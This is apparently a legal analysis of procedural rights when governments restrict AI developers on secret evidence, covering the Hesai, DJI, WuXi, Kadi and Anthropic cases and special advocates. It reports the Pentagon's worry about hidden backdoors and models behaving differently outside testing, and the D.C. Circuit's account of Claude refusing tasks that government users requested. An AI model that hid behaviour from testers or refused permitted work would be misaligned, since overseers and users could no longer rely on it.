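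Garcia (2026) applied the rule from the Iranian cases in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, and held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified materials and let it respond before relisting it. The government had argued that a warned company might hide its ties to China by creating new entities or concealing who owned it. Garcia replied that nobody had explained how a warning would lead Hesai to do that. Hesai was publicly traded, and it already knew that the Pentagon suspected it because it was on the list.

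The government also argued that any violation was harmless because Hesai had not identified new evidence that might have changed the result. A district judge had agreed, but the appeals court did not, because Hesai had been unable to tailor its arguments to evidence it had never seen and the October decision had added new reasons. This is a much better rule for secret evidence than the Ninth Circuit's because it does not require a company to predict how it would answer an accusation it does not know. But it covers only unclassified materials, and Hesai stayed on the list while the Pentagon corrected its procedure.

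The drone maker DJI had lost a similar claim four days earlier, in an opinion by the same judge. The Pentagon had listed DJI several times without advance notice. A company that challenges an official label must show that it lost more than its reputation, either because the law automatically shuts it out of some government work or because the label has largely driven it out of its trade. Hesai argued the first. On appeal, DJI argued only the second, which is difficult for the market leader to show. Garcia (2026) noted in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that DJI had forfeited the argument about government work, which later succeeded for Hesai.

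The two rulings are therefore consistent, and DJI's loss doesn't mean a company in its position has no right to notice. This first step would probably be easier for an AI developer under a halt order than it was for either company, because the order itself would stop sales and interrupt contracts.

DJI did win on a different point. The Pentagon's report had a section on how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and officials had blacked out everything except the heading. The district judge upheld the finding without reading the hidden text, relying on other parts of the report and the government lawyers' arguments. Garcia held that a court may judge an agency only on the reasons the agency gave at the time, and the judges could not tell whether the hidden reason had anything to do with the facts the lawyers cited. Garcia sent the question back to the district judge, who may read the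 classified record and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it.

Another part of the ruling shows what DJI may have lost by not seeing the evidence earlier. The Pentagon relied on a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 technology centres, and that such centres receive tax breaks and subsidies. DJI's lawyers told the court that the company had never received assistance through this recognition. Garcia gave their statement no weight, because a lawyer's assertion is not evidence. If officials had shown DJI the article before listing the company, DJI could have sent them its tax records, which would have become part of the administrative record.

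### The European cases

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets within days. Nobody told him why. In *Kadi I* (2008), the EU Court of Justice accepted that a first freeze must come as a surprise, but held that the EU should have told Kadi its grounds at the time or as quickly as possible afterward. Without them, he could not defend himself and the court could not review whether the freeze was lawful. The court annulled the freeze but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

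The European Commission then got a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his comments and listed him again. In *Kadi II* (2013), the Court of Justice had to decide how much such a summary was worth. It set out a procedure:

1. The authority must give the person reasons specific enough to answer.
2. If he disputes them, the authority has to show that they are well founded. He does not have to prove his innocence.
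3. The authority cannot use secrecy as a ground for refusing to show its evidence to the judges.
4. The judges decide whether security really prevents disclosure to him. If it does not and the authority still refuses, they ignore the hidden material.
5. If security does prevent disclosure, they look for a compromise, such as a summary. They also consider whether his inability to reply makes the hidden evidence less convincing.

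A single well-founded reason can be enough to keep someone on the list, but Kadi's listing still failed. One allegation, about companies in Albania that supposedly financed extremists, was too vague because it included neither the companies' names nor the dates of the financing. Most of the others were specific enough, but Kadi had answered them in detail and the EU had no evidence for them beyond the summary. By then the UN committee had removed him from its list.

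Later that year the court applied the same approach to a company. The EU had sanctioned Fulmen, an Iranian electrical firm, for allegedly installing equipment at a nuclear site near Qom. EU officials said their evidence came from confidential sources. They gave the judges neither the evidence nor a summary of it, and Fulmen won. If an AI agency accused a developer of supplying a foreign army and gave a court nothing beyond the accusation, it would lose under this rule even if the accusation were true.

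*ZZ v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013) concerned a French and Algerian national whom Britain had refused to readmit on security grounds. He had a special advocate but knew very little of the case against him. The Court of Justice distinguished the grounds for a decision from the evidence behind them. A state may have to withhold evidence to protect a life or an intelligence method, but it must always tell the person "the essence of the grounds". This is close to a gist, the minimum a person must know about a case to answer it effectively.

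In *protectus* (2024), the Court of Justice extended this reasoning to a Slovak company that had lost its clearance to handle classified information. The state could keep the classified evidence from the company and require official consent before the company's lawyer saw it. But the company had to receive the substance of the grounds, and the national court had to be able to read everything. If that court found the secrecy unjustified and officials still refused to disclose, it had to decide the case on the disclosed material alone.

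American courts require the government to disclose less than European courts do. Under the Iranian cases and *Hesai*, a company has a right to the unclassified materials, however little they contain, and judges may uphold a decision on secret evidence the company knows nothing about. *Al Haramain* comes closer to the European rule, but it requires a summary only where one is feasible. In Europe, the government must disclose at least the essence of the grounds, and if it is unwilling to, it may have to give up the decision.

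### Restricting a model under the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or recall a general-purpose model, or take milder steps to reduce a risk. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" and can make any commitments the provider offers binding. Although the Act calls these measures requests, a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

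Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, adapted as necessary. The Commission must state the "exact grounds" for a measure, communicate it without delay and explain how to challenge it. Before acting, it must normally give the provider at least ten working days to be heard. It can skip this step if the matter is too urgent, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

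With these rights, Anthropic would have received exact grounds with the June suspension order, even if the Commission had acted the same evening, and would have had a right to a prompt review afterward. The weak point is Article 78, which requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, national security interests and classified information. The Act does not explain how to state exact grounds when they are confidential. The Court of Justice would probably apply its own case law, so the provider could expect at least the essence of the grounds.

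In the water-pump case, the Commission would therefore have to tell the company which version of its chatbot had written code to disable pumps, and which type of pump. An allegation of "serious risk to infrastructure" would be too vague, for the same reason as the allegation about the Albanian companies.

The Act has another gap because it leaves national security to the member states. A French or German agency with an intelligence report might act under national law instead, and Article 94 would not apply. The developer's rights would then depend on that country's courts and on whether the order involved some other part of EU law.

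### The governments' replies

Governments object that even a careful summary can expose a source, for example if the tip was about a meeting that only four people attended. Under the European rule, officials must then either endanger the source or lose the case. Sometimes a dangerous model would stay in use as a result, and the judges who applied the rule would be partly responsible.

This objection is strong when the evidence concerns people, but much weaker when it concerns what a model can do. OFAC cannot verify a payment made in 2003 by repeating it. An AI agency that learns of a dangerous capability from an informant can test the model for it and base its order on the result, without mentioning the informant. It would need the secret evidence only for the first few days, unless its tests could not reproduce the capability, and then it should doubt the report.

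Governments also argue that judges are poor at assessing threats, and the Supreme Court took a similar view in *Egan*. But a third case about the 1260H list shows that many mistakes in a file have little to do with predicting threats.

WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, met Pentagon officials in 2024 and 2025 to deny any ties to the Chinese military. They blacklisted it anyway in June 2026. They published a one-sentence justification, which began with the claim that a Chinese state body indirectly owned the company. The company did not see the internal report behind that sentence until after it had sued, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026).

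The report claimed that a state-owned group held 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund, but its sources showed that the fund had put 5.32% of its own money into WuXi shares. WuXi calculated that this stake was worth about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company. The report also described WuXi as a research partner of Chinese universities when it had worked as an outside laboratory. The judge pointed out that this reasoning would also make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company.

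The judge blocked the listing on August 7, after WuXi had lost customers it might never get back. Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List* (2026) reported that the Pentagon removed the company in November. The Pentagon kept the right to list WuXi again on other grounds, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026).

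WuXi disputed the published sentence on the day of the listing, but it could not correct a misreading it did not know about. An unclassified summary should therefore include the facts officials rely on, such as the fund's name and the percentage, as well as the conclusion they draw.

The judge could find these mistakes by comparing the report with its sources, without assessing any threat from China. WuXi's lawyers had shown him where to look. The Pentagon had identified no classified evidence. If the page about the fund had been classified, WuXi would never have read it, and the judge would have had to notice on his own that the 5.32% was a share of the fund.

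## Contesting an order: the two court rulings on Anthropic's exclusion

Three months before the Pentagon blacklisted WuXi, it excluded Anthropic from defence work, partly because an official misunderstood how the company's models run. Anthropic sued in two courts on the same day. A judge in California ruled for the company in August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in September. The reasons both courts discussed are now public, but Anthropic did not have them when the exclusion took effect. The cases are therefore a good test of how much a company can correct once it sees the accusation.

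The dispute began over the contract terms under which American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Those terms barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, wanted terms that allowed "all lawful uses". On February 24, 2026, he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Letters dated March 3 made the designation official and, according to Mayer Brown (2026), covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services.

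These orders limited what the government and its contractors could buy. Claude stayed available, whereas Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June, and the Pentagon's offices had up to 180 days to remove Claude. Government lawyers told the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Hegseth's announcement had barred contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the lawyers later conceded that no statute let him do that. Even so, Anthropic estimated the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

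### The two statutes

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from 2010, and section 4713 of title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the Secretary exclude a supplier if someone might use its products to sabotage or spy on government systems.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
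| Required written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same two findings, and the kinds of purchase affected |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
| Special power | To limit what the Pentagon discloses | To delay notice for "an urgent national security interest" |
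| Where to sue | An ordinary federal court, unless the Pentagon has limited disclosure | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under section 3252, the Secretary must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's regulations further require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

Once the Pentagon uses its power to limit disclosure, the statute bars federal courts from reviewing action taken "under such authority". According to an analysis on Lawfare, this phrase may protect only the decision to withhold information, and Anthropic had several other routes into court. But if it also covers the exclusion itself, an official could avoid court review of an exclusion by keeping the reasons for it secret.

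Section 4713 contains no such bargain. The Secretary can act first if the matter is urgent, but he must give notice and hear the supplier "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the emergency. In the Iranian cases, Judge Sentelle had treated what a party should learn and when it should learn it as separate questions. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit the information a supplier receives, while section 4713 only lets it delay providing that information.

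### A four-page memorandum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026) that the government's entire rationale was contained in a four-page memorandum. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it and dated it March 2, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic saw it only after suing.

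Michael's main fear was that Anthropic would interfere with Claude during a military operation. Two Anthropic executives explained in declarations why the company could not do this, and the government offered no evidence to rebut them.

| What Michael claimed | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation | Once Claude is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down |
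| Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data | An installed model does not change, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it |
| Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations | It had asked only for its usage limits, and had discussed how the Pentagon could request exceptions |

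The government soon backed away from the first claim in court. In a declaration of March 17, Michael still thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. His second declaration, a week later, left this out. By the summer, the government's lawyers had written that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

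The government's remaining technical argument was that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so this danger could not justify acting without warning in March. She also noted that the government had not shown that its testing was inadequate. A better-prepared government might have tried to show this, because a model can behave well in tests and badly in rare conditions that nobody thought to test, although that worry applies to every supplier.

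Lin held that the government had violated due process. She weighed the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* and relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. In her view, the government should have warned Anthropic first unless the matter was truly urgent, and a warning would have been useful because the risk assessment depended on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology that the company "could have readily dispelled".

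The government replied that section 3252 allowed it to limit disclosure. Lin found no evidence that sensitive information had prevented the government from warning Anthropic, and noted that government lawyers had filed the entire administrative record on the public docket. If officials can publish their reasons during a lawsuit, they will find it hard to explain why they could not share them with the company beforehand.

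Lin also ruled that the government had broken section 3252. She found that an openly stated contract term is not sabotage and that nothing in the record showed Hegseth had considered less intrusive measures. Michael had written the risk assessment, which the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin concluded that the government had acted to punish Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed the company about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

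These findings are slightly in tension, because if the real aim was punishment, correcting Michael's mistake in advance might not have prevented Anthropic's exclusion. Lin answered that she could not presume a reply would have had no effect. In any case, a warning would have forced Hegseth either to drop the claim about remote control or to sign the order knowing the claim was false, and either choice would have made the case easier for a court to decide.

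### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, on September 25, two of the three D.C. Circuit judges in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion under section 4713. The Pentagon's reasons again came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, did not rest the decision on remote control.

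Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and says so publicly. Katsas reasoned that this gave the Pentagon "ample support" for its view that relying on Claude was a national security risk. The model could refuse a task a commander needs done without anyone at Anthropic intervening, so Anthropic's evidence about access to installed models does not address this concern.

Katsas supported his reasoning by citing occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred its use in an overseas military operation. Lin had considered what seem to be some of the same events and given them little weight. In her account, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.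 While talking to a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. But the company did nothing to stop that use, and its chief executive told the Pentagon before the exclusion that it had no objection.

Both judges' readings have some merit. An army can reasonably worry about a product that sometimes refuses orders. Such refusals are a good reason to buy another product, but weaker evidence that a supplier would "sabotage" or "manipulate" a system, which is what the statute covers.

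The majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had "promptly notified the company of the exclusion and its supporting rationale" and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. That was enough because section 4713 lets the Secretary postpone notice in an urgent case. The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim because it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

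How prompt the notice was depends on what counts as the rationale. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it received the notice on March 4 and the determination itself on March 19. It waited 15 days for the document containing the Secretary's findings and had to file its lawsuit before reading them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "supply chain risk". According to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the Act's definition. That was the majority's position, so the summary is almost certainly missing a "not". If so, she would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute, regardless of the constitutional questions.

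Others have criticized the majority on the same point. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) faults the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what will count as a risk.

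### Where the appeals stand

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

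The government had appealed a temporary injunction that Lin issued in March, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, Anthropic has defeated one exclusion but remains subject to the other. Even if a developer defeats an order under one statute, then, a second order issued for much the same reasons can keep most of the effect in place.

### Why the courts disagreed

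The rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system. Katsas had to decide only whether "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, a test that is easier to apply to an American company whose model is trained to refuse some requests. Wording doesn't account for Henderson's disagreement with Katsas, which was about the same words.

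The two courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, neither of which could be appealed within the government. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, whose procedure is easier to call fair because it included a later chance to respond.

Neither difference explains the disagreement about due process. Both courts apply the same constitutional rule, and by both accounts Anthropic received formal notice only after Hegseth had made his decision. The D.C. Circuit had held in *Hesai* that a company should normally see the unclassified evidence first. Its ruling on Anthropic is consistent with *Hesai* only if Anthropic's case was urgent, so the two courts disagree mostly because they differed in how closely they examined the claim of urgency.

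In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. A court that compares the harms this way will not ask for much proof that a few days mattered, whereas Judge Lin asked for that proof and found none.

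The facts favour her on this point. Hegseth had threatened the designation on February 24 and announced it on February 27, so a formal warning would not have alerted a saboteur to anything new. The Pentagon also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. Replacing software takes time, and a department can reasonably stop signing new contracts before it has removed an old product, but the Pentagon could have paused new contracts for a week while Anthropic responded to four pages.

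### If the memorandum had been classified

If Michael had classified his memorandum because it mentioned a military operation, Anthropic would have received a letter that called the company a supply chain risk but did not mention remote control. Anthropic knew the Pentagon was worried about its usage limits, so it might have guessed that remote control was a concern, but it might equally have used its reply to defend those limits.

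A judge who read only the memorandum would probably have believed the claim. Many software companies can update or disable their products remotely, so a warning that Anthropic might do so sounds plausible to anyone who does not know how the Pentagon runs Claude.

Lin's approach would still help a developer contest an order, because the government would have to produce evidence that secrecy prevented a warning and disclose the unclassified part of the file. She accepted, however, that section 3252 will often operate lawfully without advance notice, for example against a foreign supplier with no constitutional rights or in a real emergency. She did not have to decide how to handle classified material, because the record contained none. And if the Pentagon had formally limited disclosure, Anthropic would first have had to overcome the bar on review.

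Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, the developer would be worse off. The Secretary could declare the matter urgent, exclude the company and explain later. Section 4713 requires the explanation to include the basis for the decision only as far as national security allows, and the 2018 Act lets the government give classified parts of the record to the judges alone. The "supporting rationale" the developer receives could then contain only a conclusion. The ruling does not approve this, because the majority relied on Anthropic having received the reasons. A developer could fairly argue that a later hearing can adequately replace an earlier one only if the government has by then told it what it must answer.

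Anthropic would have had an unusual advantage because the Pentagon, after 18 months of vetting, had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance to support classified work. A clearance does not entitle anyone to read a particular document, but officials who had trusted the company's cleared staff with military secrets would have found it harder to explain why none of them could read an accusation about their own product.

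### What to ask for in the first days

Anthropic sued five days after the March 4 letter arrived. A developer under an emergency halt order would have less time, because it loses sales everywhere at once. Its first letter to the agency should ask for:

1. **The statute, and any special power the agency used.** The answer determines which court can hear the case and by when. For section 4713 it is the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, while the letter under section 3252 gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal to the Pentagon.
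2. **The signed determination and the risk assessment.** The letter that announces an order may contain only the required conclusions. The dates and authors of the other documents matter too. In this case they revealed that the assessment came after the announcement, and from the wrong official.
3. **Each factual claim about the product.** The developer should ask what the agency thinks the model or the company can do, and with which version. "Anthropic can shut Claude off remotely" is one sentence and discloses no source.
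4. **The urgent interest, and when it will end.** Without an end point, the agency can postpone its explanation indefinitely.
5. **A list of the conclusions that depend on secret evidence.** The developer should ask for a summary of that evidence and offer the names of any staff who already have clearance.
6. **The less intrusive measures the agency considered.** If there were none, the developer can propose some, such as freezing the installed version until both sides have tested it.

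The company should send evidence of its own before the answers arrive. An engineer can state under oath which versions are running, who can change or disable them, and who tested them. In the California case, the government complained that Anthropic had given its technical declaration to the court and not to the Pentagon. Lin rejected the complaint because the company had not known what to rebut. A developer that sends a general statement on the first day avoids this complaint and may get the statement into the administrative record before the agency makes a final decision.

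The company may also need a ruling quickly. Lin issued her temporary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the D.C. Circuit took four weeks to refuse one, while the whole suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A developer should therefore ask the court to lift the halt and, separately, to order the government to give it the determination and the unclassified evidence within a day or two. A judge who is reluctant to overrule the military about a danger may still be willing to order it to disclose four pages.

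## Having someone else test evidence the developer cannot see

A judge who orders the government to hand over its file will usually still let it withhold some pages from the developer. Someone else then has to check those pages for mistakes. The judge could do this alone or ask a technical expert for advice. It could also be done by cleared counsel, meaning the developer's own lawyer with a security clearance, or by a special advocate, who argues on its behalf in closed hearings but may not freely discuss the evidence with the developer.

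Suppose the water-pump report contains both of the mistakes imagined earlier: the testers used an out-of-date copy of the chatbot, and its code fails on any pump sold since 2019. Each reader would have a different chance of noticing them.

| Who tests the evidence | Contact with the developer after reading it | What they might find in the pump report |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | None about the secret part | A conclusion that the report's own pages do not support |
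| Cleared counsel | Continues, but counsel may not reveal the evidence | The old version, if counsel can ask about versions without giving the evidence away |
| Special advocate | The advocate needs the court's permission to send a message, but the developer may still write | The old version, if the developer has already supplied its version history |
| Technical expert | Whatever the court allows | The code's failure on newer pumps, by running it |

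### A judge alone

In the D.C. Circuit's *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2004), two Saudi pilots, Tarek Jifry and Maan Zarie, lost their American certificates because of classified reports that only the government and the judges read. They used the certificates to fly outside the United States. In August 2002 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wrote that, "based upon information available to us", the two men were a security risk, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) moved to revoke the certificates.

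The pilots appealed, and in January 2003 an administrative judge ordered the agencies to list the documents they were withholding and make key witnesses available for questioning. A week later the FAA dropped the cases, and the two agencies issued new rules under which a TSA warning automatically suspended a certificate. The TSA sent its warnings the same day. When the pilots appealed again, the administrative judge considered only whether the TSA had told them in writing that they were a threat, and ruled against them because it had.

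The TSA gave the pilots the papers it was willing to release, which left out the facts behind the accusation. The pilots swore they were not a threat and said they could not rebut evidence they had not seen. The appeals judges read the classified reports and called the basis for the TSA's conclusion "obvious". The judges may have been right, but the test was easy to meet. The rules covered anyone "suspected of posing" a threat, and the judges needed only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept that suspicion. The TSA official who made the final decision had chosen to "err on the side of caution". If the pilots had an innocent explanation, nobody who took part in the review of the classified reports could have given it.

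After the hearing, the pilots sent the court more information. The judges refused to consider it because it was not in the administrative record, and said the pilots had known it since 2001 and could have given it to the TSA. But people who don't know what they are accused of can't easily tell which facts are worth sending. The court also applied the *Mathews* balancing test without estimating the chance of a mistake. It wrote that "[w]hatever the risk of erroneous deprivation," the pilots had been able to reply and had received independent review.

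Congress had already enacted a similar arrangement in December 2003, while the pilots' case was pending. Under the U.S. Code (2017), officials may give a pilot an unclassified summary at a hearing but do not have to, and the hearing judge reads any classified evidence alone.

In *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007), Canada's Supreme Court ruled that having a judge alone review secret evidence was not enough. The government had detained Adil Charkaoui and two other men under security certificates, which it used to deport non-citizens it considered dangerous. The court accepted that the reviewing judges were independent and careful. But they saw only what ministers gave them and could not investigate, so they could not make up for the lack of an opponent who knew the evidence and could argue against it. The court gave Parliament a year to fix the law, and Parliament introduced special advocates.

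### The developer's own lawyer

Lawyers with security clearances can challenge evidence that their clients cannot see. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have read classified evidence in a secure office near Washington, on condition that they do not reveal it to their clients. In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), the case against Huzaifa Parhat, a Uighur from western China, relied largely on four intelligence documents that made similar claims. His lawyers argued that some of these claims might have a single source, the Chinese government, which was not neutral about Uighurs. The D.C. Circuit found this credible and ruled that the evidence did not justify holding him as an enemy combatant. His lawyers could make this argument without asking him about the documents.

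The lawyer can't find other mistakes without the client's knowledge. If she reads that the pump test took place on May 3, she will want to ask an engineer which version was running that day, but the question would reveal the date. She could instead ask for the complete version history and look it up herself. A good lawyer can disguise many technical questions this way, but questions about people are harder to disguise. If she asks who attended a certain meeting, the client may work out who the informant is.

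British judges have considered letting a party's own lawyer see secret evidence that the party cannot, an arrangement they call a confidentiality ring. They have never used it for national security evidence in closed proceedings under the Justice and Security Act 2013. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, lists the drawbacks. The client cannot instruct the lawyer on the secret evidence, keeping the secret divides lawyer and client, and the lawyer may reveal something under pressure or by falling silent. Some lawyers would also fail the vetting, which could embarrass them.

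These objections are strongest when a disclosure could get someone killed. They are weaker for a model's test results, which are mostly about the developer's own product. In the KindHearts sanctions case, an American judge was willing to let the charity's lawyers read classified evidence once they had security clearance. But officials decide who gets clearance, and *Egan* leaves judges little room to overrule them.

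### How a special advocate works

Britain adopted special advocates after losing *Chahal v. United Kingdom* at the European Court of Human Rights in 1996. The government had tried to deport a Sikh activist on security grounds after a review in which he had no lawyer and knew only the outline of the case against him. In 1997 Parliament created a tribunal for such cases and allowed security-cleared barristers, known as special advocates, to argue against the government in the tribunal's closed hearings.

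The Attorney General appoints the advocate, who can talk freely with the excluded party until receiving the secret evidence. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to send the party a message about the case, and the government sees the proposed wording and can object. The party may still write to the advocate, who can acknowledge the letter but not answer it. When a party has two advocates, the government sometimes gives the evidence to only one of them at first, so that the other can keep talking to the party.

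A developer should make full use of the time before the advocate sees the secret evidence, while the two can still talk freely. It can give the advocate its version history, safeguard settings and a list of questions to ask about any test result, such as how many attempts the testers made. With the version history, the advocate can spot that a test used an out-of-date model without having to ask anyone. The developer can also keep writing to the advocate after the advocate has seen the evidence.

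Special advocates do best with mistakes that are visible in the government's own papers. In 2019 the Campaign Against Arms Trade persuaded the Court of Appeal that Britain had acted unlawfully by licensing arms exports to Saudi Arabia without trying to decide whether earlier Saudi air strikes had broken the laws of war. Ouseley concluded that the group could not have won without the secret documents, because courts otherwise presume that officials have followed a proper process. An advocate could notice the missing step by reading the file, but a barrister reading the pump report would not learn that manufacturers changed their pumps in 2019.

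### When Britain requires a gist

In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a terrorism suspect who could not see the secret evidence must still be told enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions. The suspect, AF, was under a control order, which restricted his movements and contacts. The government could keep its sources and the details secret, but the hearing would be unfair if AF received only general assertions and the case against him depended decisively on secret evidence.

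This duty to give a gist does not cover every case. In *Tariq v. Home Office* (2011), the Supreme Court refused a gist to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. Courts have also commonly refused one to claimants suing the government in closed hearings under the Justice and Security Act 2013, which extended such hearings to most civil cases. Parliament passed the Act because of *Al Rawi v. Security Service* (2011), in which former Guantánamo prisoners sued the British government over their treatment. The Supreme Court held that judges could not try an ordinary damages claim partly in secret unless Parliament allowed it.

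Under the 2013 Act, a judge must let the government withhold any item whose disclosure would damage national security. The judge must consider ordering a summary of the withheld material, but the summary must not cause such damage either. But nothing in the Act can override the right to a fair trial, and where that right requires a summary, the claimant must get one.

A developer challenging a halt order would probably have a better claim to a gist than Tariq had, because the state would be stopping its business. The closest precedent concerns Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with it, alleging links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that the bank must receive enough information to refute the allegations where it could, not merely to deny them.

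When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2013, the government asked the judges to read a secret judgment from the court below. They reluctantly held a short closed hearing and found it had been pointless, because nothing in the judgment affected their reasoning. The bank won on public grounds. The Treasury had not heard from the bank before acting, and it had not explained why it singled out Bank Mellat when other Iranian banks posed much the same risk. The second ground resembles a comparator test. If several other models can do what the halted one did, the developer may be able to show that the order is arbitrary without anyone opening the secret file.

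### Closed hearings on investment orders

Britain now uses special advocates in disputes over government orders on foreign investment, which are its closest equivalent to a halt order against an AI company. In December 2022 a minister ordered LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, to sell Upp, a broadband start-up. According to Travers Smith's *Stringent UK company and data protection laws are no defence*, officials feared that the owner could use customer data for espionage, disrupt the network or influence Upp's strategic decisions.

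In *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (High Court, 2024), LetterOne accepted that its purchase had created a risk to national security. It argued that the minister should have chosen milder measures, such as outside audits, government approval of directors and limits on what LetterOne's staff could see. It also complained that officials had not told it enough about the risks or let it answer their doubts about those measures. Two special advocates represented it in the closed part of the hearing. The judge rejected the whole claim. Covington's *Five takeaways from the first court challenge to a UK NSIA* (2025) notes that courts review the process behind such orders rather than their merits, and give ministers wide discretion. A special advocate may therefore lose even after showing that an official was probably wrong.

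The procedure was also slow. The government applied for closed proceedings in April 2023, and the court ruled in February 2024 on what the government could withhold. The hearing took place in July 2024, ten months after LetterOne sold Upp to Virgin Media O2 for less than it had invested. The judgment came that November, 19 months after the government's application.

A later case moved much faster. When FTDI Holding challenged another investment order, the court approved closed proceedings within four days and made its first decision on withholding evidence a month later, in January 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026). Those two steps still took 35 days, while the whole suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18. Special advocates could help with an emergency halt order only if they already had clearance and the court could sit within days.

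### What Ouseley found and what the advocates say

Ouseley's review covered the 2013 Act's first five years, when there were 54 applications for closed proceedings, 35 in England and Wales and 19 in Northern Ireland. Judges granted most of them and never revoked a declaration allowing closed proceedings. The Ministry of Justice reported 13 applications in the year to June 2025, and again no revocations. Eleven of the 13 concerned Afghans seeking to move to Britain or bring relatives there, so few British judges or special advocates can have much experience of technical evidence about a company's product.

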